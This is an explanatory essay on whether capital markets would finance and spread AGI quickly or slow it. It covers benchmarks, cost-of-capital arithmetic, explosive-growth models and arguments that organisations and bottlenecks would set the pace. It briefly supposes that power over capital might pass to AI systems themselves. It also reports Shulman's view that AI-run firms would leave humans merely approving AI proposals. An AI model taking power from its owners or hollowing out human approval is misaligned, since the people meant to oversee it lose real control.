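# Would Capital Markets Spread an AI That Outperforms Humans, or Hold It Back?

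## The question and the economics behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all the tasks people do for pay, at least as well as people and at a competitive cost. No such system exists yet. Economists, investors and AI researchers disagree about what would follow if one did, especially about whether the owners of capital would put it to work across the economy within a few years or whether something would hold it back. Capital markets are the markets in shares, bonds and private loans through which savings reach companies. They matter because AGI would need data centres, power plants and robots on a very large scale, and someone has to pay for these before they earn anything.

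The economic effects of AGI depend partly on how it is defined. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, define it as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. The economist Tom Cunningham, in *Taking AGI Literally*, uses a stricter definition that requires AI to do every task any human can do, including physical tasks through a robot. The management scholar Ethan Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, uses a looser one. He counts only intellectual work at a computer, which he admits leaves out most actual jobs, and on that basis he calls Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI. The definition in the opening sentence includes physical work such as roofing and nursing but allows a few tasks to stay with people. It also adds a condition on cost,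 because a robot plumber that costs ten times a plumber's wage would pass Cunningham's test but leave the plumbing trade unchanged. Some writers instead use the term transformative AI, meaning AI that changes living standards or survival prospects on a historic scale. People who agree about what AI will be able to do can still disagree about whether it will have that effect.

AI at the end of 2026 falls well short of AGI, though the gap is closing fast. It does best where a computer can check the answer. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on a set of research-level mathematics problems and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates models by the length of the tasks they can finish, measured by the time a person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated that measure in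 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported that the best models now finish tasks of about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models do worse at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Benchmarks may also overstate what models can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts extrapolations of METR's measure at 33 times the task length that OpenAI records in its own work, and 41 times the length that Google records. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on real freelance projects, from architecture to video. The share on which human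 judges found the best system as good as the paid professional rose from 2.5% when the index began to 15.8% less than a year later, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The research institute Epoch AI tried models on its own staff's work. The two leading models met 65% of the criteria it applies to employees, but Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, concluded that a manager would have rejected or sent back every task. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that newer models also missed the standard. None of these tests covers physical work.

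### Three questions in one

The question of whether capital markets would "absorb" or "constrain" AGI combines three questions, and a person can sensibly answer yes to one and no to another.

- Will investors finance AGI? The money goes out years before the revenue comes in, and investors who doubt they will get it back have no reason to lend, however able the machine.
- Will firms be able to use it, and will the law let them? A hospital may own the software and lack the right to let it prescribe. A factory may have every permit and no spare electricity.
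- Will the present owners and laws still govern capital afterwards? Today shareholders elect boards, courts enforce contracts and parliaments set taxes. AGI might leave all of that standing, or it might move power to the companies that run the AI, to a government, or to AI systems themselves.

Capital markets would absorb AGI if investors financed it and firms adopted it much as they did earlier technologies, with existing owners and companies still in control and existing laws still in force. AGI would be constrained if it spread more slowly than its abilities and costs alone would suggest, because it lacked finance, permission or some complementary input. Neither term fits a world in which AGI reaches every sector in five years and today's shareholders no longer control anything.

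The questions also have different timescales. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when widely used products contain it and when productivity or employment measurably shifts. Economists call the spread of a working technology through firms and sectors diffusion. Sarma and colleagues note that in American manufacturing, the sector-wide gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. But they warn against assuming the same lag for AI, since software travels over existing networks (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months) and a capable enough AI might help install itself.

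They also cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for "full automation of labor" was 2116. This 69-year gap is weak evidence that diffusion will be slow. Sarma and colleagues say that the later date requires deployment as well as capability, but they also list the gap as an example of how much a question's wording affects the answers.

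### How capital markets move money

A company that wants to build a data centre, or to reorganise its offices around AI, can pay in several ways. It can use retained profits, the earnings it has not paid out to shareholders, without needing an outsider's consent. It can sell new shares, which give buyers part ownership and a claim on whatever remains after the company has paid everyone else. Because shareholders are the first to lose money if a project fails, they expect a higher return if it succeeds. The company can also sell bonds, which are loans divided into tradable pieces with fixed interest. Bondholders care mainly about repayment, since they gain nothing if profits turn out ten times larger than planned. Or it can borrow through private credit, loans that investment funds and insurers negotiate directly with the borrower, often at a higher rate and with conditions that suit the project.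 AI companies use all of these sources. Global corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

However the company funds a project, it has to offer investors a return they could not get elsewhere at the same risk. The cost of capital is the yearly return they require before they will fund the project. If half the money comes from shareholders who want 14% and half from lenders who want 6%, the cost of capital is 10%, leaving tax aside. Retained profits also have a cost, because shareholders could have invested the cash elsewhere. A project generally gets funded when its expected return exceeds its cost of capital. The expected return is an average over possible outcomes, so a one-in-five chance of an enormous profit can attract shareholders, though it can still deter every lender.

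High returns do not usually last. If one firm earns 40% a year on a warehouse full of AI chips, other firms will build their own. Supply grows, prices fall, and returns fall towards the cost of capital. Patents, licences or a shortage of chips and electricity can slow this process, sometimes for a long time. Otherwise, customers get most of the benefit through lower prices. AGI could therefore be worth a great deal to the world and still be a poor investment for the people who paid for it. Investors who foresee this may hold back, but they may also fail to foresee it and build too much.

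### When does a firm adopt?

So far the firm has been raising money to supply AI. The firms that might use it face a calculation of their own, and the tool for it is present value, the amount today that is worth as much as a stream of money in the future. At a cost of capital of 10%, $1.10 next year is worth $1 now, because an investor could turn the one into the other. A saving of *S* dollars a year that lasts for ever, at a cost of capital *r*, has a present value of

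*S*/(1 + *r*) + *S*/(1 + *r*)² + *S*/(1 + *r*)³ + … = *S*/*r*.

A firm adopts the AI when the present value of its savings exceeds the one-off cost of switching, which includes new systems, retraining, severance pay, and months of running the old process alongside the new one.

An invented example shows how much can depend on how many workers a firm may replace. A firm employs 100 clerks at $60,000 each, or $6 million a year. An AI that can do all their work costs $8 million to install and $1 million a year to run, however much of the work it takes over. The firm's cost of capital is 10%. In one case, the firm may replace all the clerks. In the other, a rule requires it to keep 70.

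| | All 100 clerks replaced | 70 clerks kept |
|---|---|---|
| Wages saved each year | $6.0 million | $1.8 million |
| Running cost of the AI | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Net saving each year | $5.0 million | $0.8 million |
| Present value if it lasts for ever | $50 million | $8 million |
| Cost of installation | $8 million | $8 million |
| Gain from adopting | $42 million | nothing |

The AI is the same in both columns and can do every clerk's job. If the rule makes the firm keep 70 clerks, the firm exactly breaks even by installing the AI. If it had to keep one more, it would lose money.

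The project in the left-hand column would also remain worthwhile under much worse conditions. It saves 62.5% of the outlay every year, so the cost of capital would have to rise above 62.5% before the firm rejected it. Even if the saving lasted only two years, it would be worth about $8.7 million, still more than the installation costs. In the right-hand column, a rise in the cost of capital from 10% to 12% cuts the present value to $6.7 million, and the firm would reject the project. It would also do so if there were any doubt that the saving would last forever. Expensive finance therefore stops projects that some other obstacle has already made marginal.

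Rapid progress in AI can also delay adoption among firms with little to gain from it today. Suppose the firm expects the installation price to halve within a year. If all 100 clerks are replaceable, installing now gains it $42 million and waiting gains it about $41.8 million in today's money, so it installs now by a narrow margin. If 70 clerks are protected, it gains nothing by installing now and about $3.6 million by waiting, so it waits.

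Competition changes who keeps the savings, but firms still have a reason to adopt the AI. If every rival of the same size installs it and replaces all its clerks, prices will fall until adopters earn only their 10% on the $8 million, or $0.8 million a year, and the other $4.2 million goes to customers. A firm that kept all its clerks would have to sell at the new prices with the old wage bill, leaving it $4.2 million a year worse off than before the AI existed. Even a firm with no interest in AI would have to install the system or shrink. The rule leaves out what the clerks lose, and their losses are one source of political pressure for laws that would keep them in their jobs.

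A legal rule is one way to end up in the right-hand column, but today the more common reason is that the AI cannot do the remaining work, or does it so unreliably that somebody has to check it. Hong and colleagues make this point about their 65%. The output can help, but a firm still has to pay someone to find and fix each mistake. Nor can the firm simply have another AI do the checking. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for its freelance projects and calibrated it on older models, but the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human judges had accepted 6.25%. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) also observe, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, that many tasks already do not justify the price of Fable 5.2, the Anthropic model that Mollick praised. Once an AI's work is good enough, though, it can take over a task quickly. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from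 its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

AGI would by definition remove most technical obstacles of this kind. Cunningham argues that AGI has not arrived if some human task is still a bottleneck, meaning an input or task that limits output however cheap everything else becomes. That follows from his definition, which covers every task. It follows less strictly from a definition that covers "nearly all" tasks, since the rest might depend on the few left over. Neither definition covers the limits set by land, energy and minerals, which he accepts would constrain growth in the end, or by law, which he expects people to evade or escape as the rewards for doing so grow. Installation is also left out, and an AI that can do a clerk's work at a fraction of the wage can still cost too much to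 bring into a particular firm.

People who accept all of this arithmetic still disagree about which column most of the economy would be in. One view is that the savings would be so large, and falling behind so costly, that investors and competing firms would put AGI to work in every sector within years. Cunningham leans this way; he finds that output soon doubles every year when he adds AGI to a standard growth model as extra labour. Another view is that organisations, physical bottlenecks, law and political opposition would slow adoption for decades. Its defenders point to what firms have done so far with AI that already works. A third view is that AGI would change the ownership, company rules and states through which people govern capital, so today's investors and legislators might no longer decide how many clerks stay.

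## The view that competition would carry AI into every sector quickly

The firm with 100 clerks installed the AI immediately when it was free to replace all of them. People who expect AGI to spread within years think that nearly every firm would be in that position, and that investors would supply the equipment because no other investment would pay as well. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who has thought about the effects of cheap, highly capable AI for about twenty years, gave one of the fullest statements of this view in a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*.

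### What a year of machine work is worth

Shulman starts from Nvidia's H100, a chip that was already on sale for about $30,000. He thinks its raw computing power is close to that of a human brain, although it has less memory. Suppose software could use this power as well as a skilled professional uses a brain. Millions of Americans earn more than $100 an hour, many of them managers, engineers, lawyers or doctors. At $100 an hour, 300 hours of work would pay for the chip. A machine needs no sleep or holidays, so it could work all 8,760 hours of the year, producing work worth $876,000.

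Those are today's wages, and they would fall once millions of machines competed for the same work. But even at $5 an hour, a year of continuous work would bring in $43,800, more than the price of the chip, though some of that would go to electricity. The chips would also cost more if manufacturers had to expand quickly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced ones, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and owned plant and equipment worth about $100 billion, which normally stays in use for years. To recover the full $100 billion from a single year's customers, it would have to charge almost two and a half times as much. If the price of an H100 rose in proportion, the chip would still pay for itself in about a month of continuous work at $100 an hour.

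Shulman makes similar estimates for other machinery. Industrial robots cost $50,000 to $100,000, and with good enough software, each could replace several factory workers. The leading solar panels already generate as much energy in less than a year as it took to make them. He concludes from such figures that an economy of chips, robots and power plants could eventually double in size every few months, compared with about every 15 years for the world economy today. This conclusion is less certain than the wage arithmetic, because the energy estimates for solar panels assume that the factory making them will run for many years, as Shulman points out, and his shortest doubling times require costs to fall roughly tenfold again. He thinks this is plausible because the price of solar panels has already fallen from about $1,800 a watt in the 1950s to about $1.

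In his account, capital markets speed all this up. Chipmakers expand cautiously today because demand may have gone by the time a new factory opens, and because engineers are hard to find and train. With AGI, he argues, demand would no longer be in doubt, and the engineers would be software that directed human workers until there were enough robots. People would also save more. Few cut their spending to earn 2% a year after inflation, but many would to earn 100%, and they would soon have far more to invest.

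### Why firms would not wait

A large supply of AI workers would change little if firms were slow to use them, but Shulman expects competition to push firms to adopt them. As 80,000 Hours summarises his argument, companies run entirely by AIs would be faster and cheaper than those that wait for human decisions, and would gradually drive them out of business. Management is among the best-paid work, so owners would gain more from automating it than from automating most other jobs. A board that kept a human chief executive would give up shareholder returns, and in a competitive industry it might lose the company. If the law required a person to make certain decisions, Shulman expects that person to approve whatever the AI advisers proposed, much as executives already sign documents their subordinates wrote.

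Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, added that firms adopt AI slowly now partly because managers have to find out what it can do and then reorganise work around it. An AI that could do the manager's job could plan its own introduction. Shulman agreed that this was very important. Much of the $8 million that the clerks' employer spent on installation presumably paid for human work, and that cost would shrink.

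The argument is strongest where a new company can enter the market and undercut the old ones. A hospital with the only licence in town, or an electricity company with a legal monopoly, can keep its human managers without going bankrupt. A legal requirement for human approval would also slow things down more than Shulman suggests if the people signing read each decision carefully first. He still thinks a transition of this kind will probably happen, or clearly begin, within 20 years of the interview.

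### A growth model in which investors can build labour

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put the same idea into the models that economists use for whole economies. A standard version is

*Y* = *A* *K*ᵃ *L*¹⁻ᵃ,

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, *L* is labour, and *A* stands for know-how, or how much an economy gets out of its capital and labour. The exponent *a* is about 0.3 in rich countries.

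If investors double the capital while the number of workers stays the same, output is multiplied by 2⁰·³, a rise of 23%. Doubling the capital again costs twice as much and adds only another 23%. Eventually another machine is not worth building, because there is nobody to run it. These diminishing returns are why saving alone cannot keep an economy growing in the standard model.

If AGI can do a worker's job, labour (*L*) includes chips and robots, which investors can buy. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output, because 2⁰·³ × 2⁰·⁷ = 2. Economists call this constant returns to scale. The extra output can be invested in the next doubling, which doubles output again, and growth can continue until land, energy or something else that nobody can build runs short.

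How fast such an economy grows depends on the price of an AI worker and on how much people save. Erdil and Besiroglu fit the model to American data and find that, with the best division of investment between AI workers and other capital, the growth rate is

*g* = 1,262 × *s* / *c*⁰·⁷,

where *s* is the share of output that people save and *c* is the price of an AI worker in dollars. They put that price at $15,000, based on chip prices in 2023 and a middling estimate of the brain's computing power. The formula then reduces to about 1.5 times the saving rate. If people save 20% of output, which is ordinary for a Western country, the economy grows by 30% a year. That is the usual threshold for explosive growth, and about ten times the recent growth rate of the world economy.

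The result depends heavily on things the formula leaves out. It ignores wear, yet the $15,000 assumes that a chip lasts three years. If a third of the AI workforce and 5% of other capital wear out every year, growth at a 20% saving rate drops to about 9%, and people would have to save about 35%, as some East Asian countries have, to get it back to 30%. The $15,000 also leaves out robots. Adding a $100,000 industrial robot to each AI worker would raise the saving rate needed for 30% growth to 83%, even if nothing wore out. But the price of computing was halving about every two and a half years when Erdil and Besiroglu wrote, and after two halvings a 20% saving rate would give growth of over 50% for work that needs no robot, even after wear. So the model makes very fast growth plausible for office work, and for manual work only if robots become much cheaper.

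### Why new ideas push returns above one

So far *A* has stayed fixed. Unlike a machine, a piece of know-how can serve every factory at once, so an economy that doubles its factories does not need to invent everything again. If it spends part of its extra output on research, *A* rises too, and with AGI, investors can buy researchers as well as machines.

The gain from more research is modest, because ideas get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which implies that doubling research effort eventually multiplies *A* by 2⁰·³², or about 1.25. Doubling capital, labour and research together multiplies output by 2 × 1.25 = 2.5. Returns to scale are thus 1 + 0.32 = 1.32, and when they exceed 1, each doubling of output takes less time than the one before.

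This allows for some scarcity of land or minerals. Returns to capital and labour could be as low as 0.68, meaning that doubling both would raise output by only 60%, and research would still make up the difference. Taken literally, the equation implies that output becomes infinite at some date. Erdil and Besiroglu do not expect that, but they calculate that humanity could use about a thousand times as much energy as it does now, and build on about a hundred times as much land, before running out. If AGI arrives this century, they think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not. They consider each obstacle they examined, including regulation, unlikely to prevent it by itself.

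### Other models, and who pays for the computers

Restrepo (2025), in *We Wont be Missed*, reaches a calmer result from similar premises. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, assumes that AGI can do all work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He separates "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy or advancing science, from "accessory" work, such as fine dining, which can stay the same size while the economy grows. All the bottleneck work is eventually automatic. Output is then

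*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is computing power, *H* is human labour measured by the computing power it would take to replace it, and *A* converts the total into output. Before AGI, extra computers are worth little without people to work with them. Afterwards the two simply add up. Since *H* stays roughly constant, output ends up growing at the same rate as computing power, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. If AI also does the research, growth is somewhat faster. With Bloom's estimate, computing power that grew by 20% a year would give output growth of about 26%. That rate stays constant, so there is no explosion.

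The two models treat ideas similarly but differ on investment. Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that people reinvest a fixed share of output, so a richer economy buys more computers, which make it richer still. Accelerating growth therefore depends on savers continuing to put the same share of a rapidly growing income into AI. Neither model includes lenders who might refuse to finance that investment.

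Cunningham bases the growth of computing power on present trends. He assumes 100 million AI workers, about one for every H100-equivalent chip likely to exist in 2030, all in the United States and doubling in number every year. Before long, the effective workforce also roughly doubles every year. He says this would at first raise GDP by a third each year, but his assumptions imply a rise of 59%, because with labour's share of income at two-thirds, doubling the workforce multiplies output by 2²ᐟ³. Capital then catches up, and output roughly doubles every year.

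*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a RAND study by Sytsma (2025), projects much slower growth. It compares a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where AI works independently and can replace them. Across 1,000 simulations with different values for the unknowns, the economy with agents is on average 3.55 times as large by 2045 ("nearly four times" in the report's preface). A few runs with very high growth raise that average. Median growth is 4.6% a year with agents and 2.0% without, which makes the economy with agents about 65% larger after 20 years. In about 2% of runs, the economy without agents ends up larger.

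Even average growth in Agent World, 5.8% a year, is far below 30%. Much of the difference comes from how much the two economies invest in AI. Erdil and Besiroglu's economy saves 20% of its output and puts 70% of that into AI workers, so it spends 14% of its output on them. Sytsma considers shares between 0.3% and 10%. The two inputs that affected the results most were this share and the number of AI agents that a given amount of computing power can support.

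The speed at which firms put AI to work is also mostly an assumption.

| Source | Who pays for the computing power | How soon firms use it |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours (Shulman) | Investors seeking very high returns | Quickly, because rivals would drive out firms that waited |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Savers, who invest a fixed share of output | At once, or after a delay of a few years in one variant |
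| Restrepo | Nobody in particular; the supply simply grows | As soon as computing power has no better use |
| Cunningham | Nobody in particular; present trends continue | At once, or gradually in one variant |
| Sytsma | Savers, who invest 0.3% to 10% of output | At once, with no transition costs or political backlash |

None of the formal models includes an installation bill like the one the clerks' employer faces, or a rule like the one that protects 70 of its jobs. Restrepo does distinguish work that AI can do from work worth giving to it, but the only cost he counts is computing power.

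Cunningham makes the most direct attempt to allow for slow adoption. He supposes that the economy closes only 3.5% of the gap between its actual and potential output each year, so half of any gap remains after 20 years. If potential output doubles every year, after five years it is 32 times its starting level, and 3.5% of the gap is more than the economy's entire original output. By then actual output has nearly tripled, and a few years later it too is nearly doubling every year. This result holds only if a bigger gap always makes firms change faster. A bigger gap would not speed up adoption if firms could reorganise only a fixed number of offices a year, or builders could finish only a fixed number of power stations. Wiblin's argument that AI would do the reorganising is the reason to think they could keep up.

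### Objections to the growth model

Samuel Hammond's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) is a detailed technical reply to Erdil and Besiroglu. Hammond expects AI to speed up growth a good deal but thinks their model proves much less than it seems to.

Hammond's main complaint is about the exponent. If doubling everything that investors can build exactly doubles output, growth never slows. If output slightly less than doubles, growth eventually fades, and if it slightly more than doubles, growth accelerates without limit. Economists cannot measure returns to scale precisely enough to tell these cases apart, so he is right that the model is little use for predicting the distant future. The difference matters less over a few decades. An economy that starts out growing at 30% a year, with no new ideas and an exponent of 0.9 instead of 1, still grows at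 24% when its capital and AI workforce have grown tenfold, and at 19% when they have grown a hundredfold.

Hammond also doubts that the return on research would stay at 0.32. He expects it to drift towards zero without a major technological breakthrough, because each extra worker would add less and less. He compares AI workers to Qatar's migrant labourers, who are so easy to replace that employers treat them badly. Cunningham replies that Bloom and colleagues found a low return on research, which is different from a declining one. Low wages in Qatar also don't mean that extra workers add nothing to its total output. Still, nobody has seen what happens when an economy multiplies its researchers a thousandfold, and Erdil and Besiroglu admit that they are applying their models well beyond past experience. If the return fell to zero, growth would stop accelerating but could still be very fast,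 since the calculation with $15,000 workers did not rely on new ideas.

A further objection is that increasing returns in one business may not add up to increasing returns for the economy. In Hammond's example, a pizzeria that sells more pizza can spend more on improving production, and so sells even more. But when its customers tire of pizza and turn to hamburgers, better ways of making pizza are not much use. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of 0.32 should already reflect such losses, because it covers the American economy as a whole rather than a single industry. The size of the increasing returns is still uncertain, however. Hammond quotes the growth economist Charles Jones, who says that there has been remarkably little work on how large the increasing returns from shared ideas are.

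Demand is a harder problem, because somebody has to buy what the machines produce. Hammond argues that if owners spent all their income on more machines, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. He adds that wants have limits. The comedian Jay Leno owns far more cars than most people could afford, but he has only 24 hours a day to enjoy them. Cunningham thinks limited wants are irrelevant, and he is probably right for the first decade or two. Erdil and Besiroglu note that in most countries, giving everyone the living standard of the richest residents would multiply output many times over without any new technology. They also consider a world in which human workers must provide a quarter of the things people want, and people are reluctant to accept substitutes. Output could still rise about eightfold, which is roughly eight years of growth at 30%.

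But people with unmet wants also need money. In Restrepo's model, total wages end up no lower than before AGI, but they stop growing, and almost all the additional income goes to the owners of computing power. Most households could then buy much more only if they owned shares or received money from the state. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that citizens would become extremely rich if their governments just kept redistributing at present rates. If governments did less, companies would depend increasingly on sales to a small group of owners and to one another, and investors who expected this would have reason to build less. The growth models leave out this possibility because they fix the rate of investment, or the growth of computing power, in advance.

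Hammond predicts that growth will accelerate dramatically but temporarily. He struggles to imagine growth of 30% a year lasting, partly because he doubts that present institutions could survive it. He also argues that the faster the economy grows, the sooner it will reach its new ceiling and slow down.

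## The view that organisations and bottlenecks would set the pace

Most of these growth models assume that firms use AI as soon as it can do a job. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that learning to use it well is the slow part. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, and expect AI to spread as those did, through existing firms and institutions and under human control. They offer this as the median outcome and put no probabilities on it.

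### A speed limit at every stage

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the development and spread of AI into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, then companies build products with it, people and firms begin to use the products, and finally organisations, laws and habits change to suit the technology. They call this last stage diffusion in the essay, using the word more narrowly than usual. Narayanan calls it adaptation in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

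They put the least weight on bottlenecks in invention. Researchers crowd around popular ideas, experiments need expensive computing power, and some abilities may require data that only contact with the real world can supply. But they argue that even if AI did the research itself and removed these bottlenecks, the later stages would still move at human speed.

Products take time because a model that can often do something may not do it reliably. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions. Much of what a model would need to know about a firm is in employees' heads, so the model has to learn on the job, and in some jobs mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the self-driving car, which they compare with the chess program AlphaZero in a passage quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs.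 Life*. AlphaZero surpassed every human player after only a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better cars can handle harder roads and so collect better data. But a bad driving program can kill someone, so developers could expand their road tests only gradually, and the process took more than two decades.

Experience in hospitals is another reason for caution. A sepsis prediction tool from Epic, which makes medical records software, looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

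At the next stage, people have to find out what a product is good for. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish this from deployment, which can now happen overnight. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they note that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. That figure is old now, but it shows that the number of people with access to a model can be far higher than the number who benefit from it.

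Their historical example of adaptation is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove every machine through overhead shafts and belts. Many owners at first replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts, which gained them little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work. This required new jobs and training, and often a new building. Devine (1983) calls the switch from steam to electricity perhaps the fastest and most complete energy transition, yet it took decades. Steam engines supplied about 80% of the power for driving machinery around 1900. Electric motors supplied about 78% in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used one. Steam had been slower still. The IMF (2025) summarises work by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that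 steam's gains to the British economy came only after 1830.

Reorganisation was not the only cause of the delay. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, finds that many manufacturers did not electrify even though they stood to gain a lot, and traces this partly to finance and infrastructure. A mill owner who understood electric motors still needed a loan and a power line. The history is therefore good evidence that profitable technologies can spread slowly, but it does not show how much of the delay came from people having to learn.

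Some changes also require many organisations to act together. Kapoor and Narayanan point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks. Organisations that do adopt AI may use it to speed up a step that earlier software had already made fast. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that in legal services, both sides can use AI to produce more documents without making either client better off.

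### Why declaring AGI would not shock the economy

Kapoor and Narayanan extended the argument to AGI in *AGI is not a milestone*, which they wrote after some commentators called OpenAI's model o3 a form of AGI. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which clearly worked once it exploded and affected the war almost at once. A company's announcement of AGI would be open to doubt, and AI companies have commercial reasons to make it early. It would also have no such immediate effect. The next morning, hospitals and banks would have the same staff, contracts and software, and would still have to decide what to do.

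Kapoor and Narayanan add that nobody could tell whether an AI is AGI by testing it alone. Under a definition based on paid work, such as RAND's, the answer also depends on conditions outside the AI. Whether an AI can do a medical researcher's job, for example, depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients, which they think society should not do. On this reading, AGI describes the economy as much as the AI, and people could recognise it only in retrospect.

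This is a good reason for a business not to reorganise in response to a press release, but it is less relevant to what would happen if AI could do nearly all paid work at a competitive price. Kapoor and Narayanan expect workers to move to tasks AI has not yet automated, as they have in the past, but AGI would leave few such tasks. Their other evidence mostly concerns AI that makes too many mistakes.

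Narayanan's example of radiology is more relevant. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advised medical schools to stop training radiologists because he thought deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Projections now show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan says the reason does not seem to be that anyone has identified an ability at which radiologists beat AI, and he suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. If he is right, employers may keep people even when a machine can do every measurable task in their jobs. However, a list of measurable tasks can easily omit something that radiologists do and the software cannot.

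### What the 2026 restatement concedes

AI was far more capable by November 2026, when Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects more than capabilities will. They also want serious reform of institutions and much more work on society's resilience to AI risks. They do not repeat the prediction of "decades" in any of their four main theses.

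Kapoor and colleagues take a position between those who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and those who treat present professions and rules as fixed and expect technology to fit around them. For example, a sceptic can answer the claim that AI will soon cure most diseases by pointing out that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are slow, but ask whether computer simulation or different regulation could shorten them. They also criticise resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers. In the 2025 essay, those cars illustrated how long it takes to make a product safe enough, but a year and a half later the cars work and the remaining obstacle is acceptance.

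The concession about capabilities is smaller than it may look, because Kapoor and Narayanan had already written in 2025 that their forecast did not depend on AI progress stalling. Their view of AI that improves itself has changed more. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere near it, and they barely discussed it, though they admitted in a footnote that its arrival would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong. They now take it seriously enough to make measuring it part of their research agenda. They also think the gap between AI's results on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones is growing. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents had produced.

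### The economists' version: Baumol's cost disease

Economists have a separate argument that growth would be slow even if every firm adopted AI promptly. It starts from Baumol's cost disease, an effect William Baumol described in 1967. Suppose car workers become twice as productive and their wages double. Schools then have to pay teachers more to keep them from leaving for the car factory, but each teacher still takes one class at a time. Schooling becomes more expensive relative to cars and takes up a larger share of spending. This effect helps explain why farming and manufacturing have shrunk as shares of GDP while their output grew.

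*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) applies the idea to AI. As machines get better at some tasks, those tasks become cheap and make up a smaller share of the economy. Growth then depends on whatever is essential and hard to improve. Something similar has already happened with computers. In an article quoted by Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Charles Jones observes that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but the person using it is nowhere near 100 million times more productive.

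Jones calls the tasks that hold output back "weak links". His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, although the rest of the shuttle worked.

### When 90% of tasks become nearly free

Suppose people do all the work in an economy, and AI then takes over tasks that account for 90% of it. Only people can do the other 10%. A simplified version of the formula in Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, gives the effect on output:

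*Y* = (0.9*a*ᵖ + 0.1*h*ᵖ)¹ᐟᵖ, where *p* = 1 − 1/σ.

Here *a* is the quantity of the automated tasks and *h* the quantity of the human ones. Both start at 1, so output *Y* does too. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is zero, the tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs one frame and two wheels. Tasks are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

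The table gives output as a multiple of its starting level. In the first three columns of results, the quantity of human work stays the same. In the last column, all the displaced workers retrain and move to the remaining tasks, so ten times as many people do them.

| How the tasks combine | AI tasks × 100 | AI tasks × 1,000 | AI tasks unlimited | Unlimited, and workers retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
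| Fixed proportions (σ = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Complements (σ = ½) | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 | 100 |
| Substitutes (σ = 2) | 83 | 816 | no limit | no limit |

If what AI does well and the rest are complements, the first hundredfold increase in AI work makes the economy about nine times as large, and the next tenfold increase adds only 8%. If they are substitutes, people use more of what AI does well and less of the rest, so output keeps rising. If they must be used in fixed proportions, even free AI adds nothing to output until some displaced workers learn to do the remaining jobs.

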